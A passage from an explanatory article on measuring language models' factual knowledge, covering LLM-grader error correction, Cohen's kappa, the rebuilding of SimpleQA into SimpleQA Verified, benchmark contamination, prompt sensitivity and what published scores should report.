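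*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) depends on a similar assumption. A language model judged whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. On a hand-labelled set, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 different ones, so S was 0.87 and F was 0.03. The researchers used these rates to correct the model's judgements on 65,704 pairs, and estimated the margin of error by repeating the calculation 10,000 times with randomly varied data and error rates. The hand-labelled set had no pairs of two human-written comments, so they had to assume that the same rates applied to those pairs.

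The correction is unreliable when S and F are close, because dividing by a small S − F magnifies errors. At the higher of those two rejection rates, S − F for exact match is only 0.17, so a 1-point error in A becomes an error of about 6 points in T. Switching to a better scoring rule is more sensible than correcting such a score.

A small sample can also make the corrected result meaningless. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one error rate for film recommendations was estimated from three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Crayton estimated the error rates from 48 replies for each prompt and got a corrected difference of 3.2 points, with an uncertainty range of −14.6 to 19.7. He calculates that detecting a 10-point difference between two false-positive rates would take about 290 negative examples per group.

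Finally, the formula treats the human marks as correct. People make mistakes, so at least two people should mark each sample and a third should settle disagreements, as in Kamalloo and colleagues' study.

### Why a high agreement rate is not enough

Many test makers publish only the percentage of replies on which the grader and a person agree. This percentage can be high even if the grader is useless. If a model answers 10% of a set of obscure questions correctly, a grader that rejects every reply agrees with people 90% of the time.

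Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement that would occur by chance:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

The grader that rejects everything has a kappa of 0, despite its 90% agreement.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports percentage agreement and kappa for 21 LLM graders choosing the better of two replies. On MT-Bench, a benchmark with human preferences, the graders agreed with people 79–85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.38–0.51. With both measures on a scale of 0 to 100, the average difference was 39 points on MT-Bench and 10 on RewardBench, where one of the two replies is always the right choice.

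Chance explains only part of the MT-Bench difference. With three possible verdicts and a chance rate of one third, as the paper assumes, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, not 0.48. The agreement percentages exclude comparisons that people judged to be ties, but kappa probably includes them, which would explain much of the remaining difference. The general warning still holds, but the 39 points should not be applied to graders of factual answers.

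Kappa also has a limitation when used to correct a score. The table shows three hypothetical graders that each agree with people on 92% of 1,000 replies.

| Correct replies accepted | Wrong replies accepted | Kappa | True score | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 460 of 500 | 40 of 500 | 0.84 | 50% | 50% |
| 420 of 500 | 0 of 500 | 0.84 | 50% | 42% |
| 40 of 100 | 20 of 900 | 0.46 | 10% | 6% |

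Kappa identifies the third grader as the weakest but is the same for the first two, so only S and F can distinguish them.

Grades need checking even when repeated grading gives the same results, because a grader can make the same mistake each time. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B nearly always gave the same verdict when shown a comparison again, yet it strongly favoured replies in one of the two positions. A fact grader could just as consistently reject a valid name that is missing from the list of accepted answers.

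A grader's success on one task is also weak evidence that it will succeed on another. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but the twentieth-highest on JudgeBench, which tests whether graders can recognise objectively correct replies. Test makers therefore need to check a grader on factual replies like those it will mark.

### How SimpleQA became SimpleQA Verified

Rebuilding SimpleQA showed how much a full audit can change a score. Haas and colleagues cut the benchmark from 4,326 questions to 1,000 and reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's score after each stage. Their score is a harmonic mean, which is almost the same as plain accuracy here because the model attempted nearly every question.

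| Stage | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI companies' use of their pages | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
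| Check sources for answers other than numbers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Check sources for numerical answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numerical answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

The early stages removed repetition. The original had 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and a third of all its questions asked for a date. These stages barely changed Gemini's score, partly because the researchers favoured harder questions when choosing which to keep.

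The source checks had a larger effect. The researchers removed 145 of the 1,218 questions, mostly because the questions were ambiguous or their sources disagreed, and corrected some of the other gold answers. Judging from the scores before and after these changes, Gemini answered about 36% of the removed questions correctly, compared with 56.5% of the rest.

Accepting a range of numbers then added 1.9 points without changing the set of questions. That is about 20 replies, or roughly a tenth of the numerical questions. For example, the gold answer for the number of UN Volunteers who served in 2019 is 8,282. The old instructions required the reply to match the last significant figure, so the grader rejected 8,333. The new gold answer is any number from 8,199 to 8,365. Small counts still need an exact match, while medium-sized quantities get a margin of about 1% and very large ones about 5%.

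Together, the source checks and number ranges raised Gemini's score from 54.0 to 58.4, so bad questions and overly exact numbers explain about a tenth of the 46 points it was missing. These problems matter much less here than exact match did for InstructGPT, probably because SimpleQA already used an LLM grader.

In the last stage, the researchers removed 73 questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell from 58.4 to 55.6, which implies that it had answered about 71 of them correctly. Its final score is almost the same as its score on the original benchmark because removing these easier questions lowered it by about as much as the cleaning had raised it.

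Overall, GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one, while o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. GPT-4o was one of the three models the researchers used to select hard questions, which probably explains some of its drop.

### Changes to the grader

Haas and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the grader's instructions by having the grader mark each reply ten times, with a setting that made its verdicts vary. They then read the replies for which the verdicts varied most. Many were long and added background, corrected the question or hedged.

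Under the new instructions, the grader marks only the part of a reply that answers the question and ignores extra information unless it contradicts the gold answer. If a reply mentions several candidates without settling on one, the grader records it as "not attempted", which prevents a model from earning a mark by listing every plausible name. The researchers also added more examples of refusals, such as replies claiming the information does not exist.

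This is a good way to find unclear instructions, but it misses any reply that the grader marks wrongly all ten times. It also can't be used to estimate S and F, because the replies people read were not a random sample.

### Recent scores and leaked questions

Scores on SimpleQA Verified have risen quickly. Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) reported 54.5% accuracy for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In late 2026, Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* page listed 74% for that model and 94% for the best model tested.

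A score of 94% suggests that the gold answers are now mostly correct, since a model would rarely match a wrong answer by accident. But the questions and answers are public, so a model may have learned them during training, including any wrong answers. This problem is known as contamination. A contaminated model could do well on these 1,000 questions without knowing more about other obscure subjects.

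Epoch AI suspects that contamination affected the score of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Instruct. Epoch AI's *Qwen3-Max* page lists that score as 49%, so a contaminated score need not be outstanding.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) provides direct evidence of contamination on other benchmarks. When ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a Baidu model, received a multiple-choice science question, it then wrote out other questions from the same test that were not in its prompt. MiMo-V2.5-Base solved a programming problem and then reproduced the next one in the benchmark, including a typo from the original. Testers can look for such continuations, but a model may have memorised questions without reproducing them unprompted.

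Keeping some questions private is a stronger safeguard. Google DeepMind's newer test of factual knowledge has 1,052 public and 1,052 private questions. If a model does much better on the public half, contamination is a likely cause. Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on this test and about 39% fewer on SimpleQA Verified. Because Google published the newer test after releasing Gemini 3 Pro, the similar improvement suggests that leaked questions were not the main reason for the model's higher SimpleQA Verified score.

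A tester must also make sure that web search is off. Haas and colleagues report nearly perfect scores when models can use tools, so leaving search on by mistake could make any model look extremely knowledgeable.

### How much prompt wording matters

Researchers have often found that small changes to a prompt cause large changes in a model's score. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested in *Flaw or Artifact?* whether rigid scoring was responsible. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 versions of the instructions and answer format for each, and compared the usual automatic scoring with scoring by an LLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

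On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the usual method compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. Gemma 2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, scored anywhere from 25% to 90% by this method, depending on the prompt. The standard deviation across the 12 prompts was 28 points. When the model wrote its answer and the LLM grader marked it, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points under the LLM grader, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation and is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

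Rankings became more stable too. The table shows the average correlation between the rankings that different prompts produced, where 1 means identical rankings. The first three rows cover four open models, and the last row covers all seven models.

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | LLM grader |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

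The LLM grader made no difference on MATH because the usual scorer already recognises equivalent mathematical expressions. So the problem is rigid scoring, and a well-designed scoring rule can avoid it without a language model. But on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the LLM grader changed the rankings considerably.

There is less evidence for factual questions. Hua and colleagues included SimpleQA but scored it only with the LLM grader, so they could not measure how much rigid scoring would have added to the variation between prompts. The average correlation between rankings was 0.81. People also checked GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 50 SimpleQA questions under all 12 prompts, and for 88% of the questions the answers were either all right or all wrong. Some of this consistency may come from questions the model never gets right.

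These prompts changed the instructions and format but not the question's content. The results therefore do not contradict the evidence that using another name for the subject, or reversing the question, can change whether a model answers correctly.

### Which conclusions survive

Tolerant scoring overturns many conclusions about how much a model knows, most clearly for InstructGPT. If a model answers in full sentences, a low exact-match score is very weak evidence that it lacks the knowledge.

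Kamalloo et al. and El Hamdani et al. both found that some rankings change as well, mainly when the models reply in different styles. Closely matched models can also swap places if the grader changes.

Accuracy still falls on obscure subjects after the score is corrected. The drop appears with LLM graders as well as string matching, and uneven scoring would have to be extreme to produce it. In Sun and colleagues' results, GPT-4's score on the least popular entities was less than half its score on the most popular. If GPT-4 were equally accurate on both groups, a grader that accepted no wrong replies would produce this gap only by accepting correct replies about obscure entities less than half as often as correct replies about popular ones. GPT-4 also declined to answer far more of the obscure questions, which a scoring error can't explain.

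The exact size of the fall is less certain. With the hypothetical scorers above, a true gap of 30 points could appear as anything from 11 to 37, and few studies publish separate scoring error rates for popular and obscure entities. Without those rates, researchers can't conclude that one model's knowledge falls off more steeply than another's unless the difference is very large.

### What a published score should state

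The example entries below describe the hypothetical test with 1,000 questions in each band. The corrected scores use the average difference between the scorer and the human markers.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Questions and filters | 1,000 popular and 1,000 obscure entities, with no filter for difficulty |
| Dates | Answers correct on 1 January 2025; model's stated cutoff June 2026 |
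| Test conditions | Search off, reasoning on, full prompt published |
| Refusals | 3% on popular entities and 12% on obscure ones |
| Scoring rule | Alias matching, then a named version of an LLM grader with published instructions |
| Scorer's errors | S = 0.90 and F = 0.10 for popular entities; S = 0.70 and F = 0.10 for obscure ones |
| Human check | 200 random replies per band, each marked by two people who could not see the grader's verdict |
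| Scores before correction | 74% popular, 40% obscure |
| Scores after correction | 80% ± 5 popular, 50% ± 7 obscure |
| Possible contamination | Half the questions public since March 2026; score on the private half 1 point lower |
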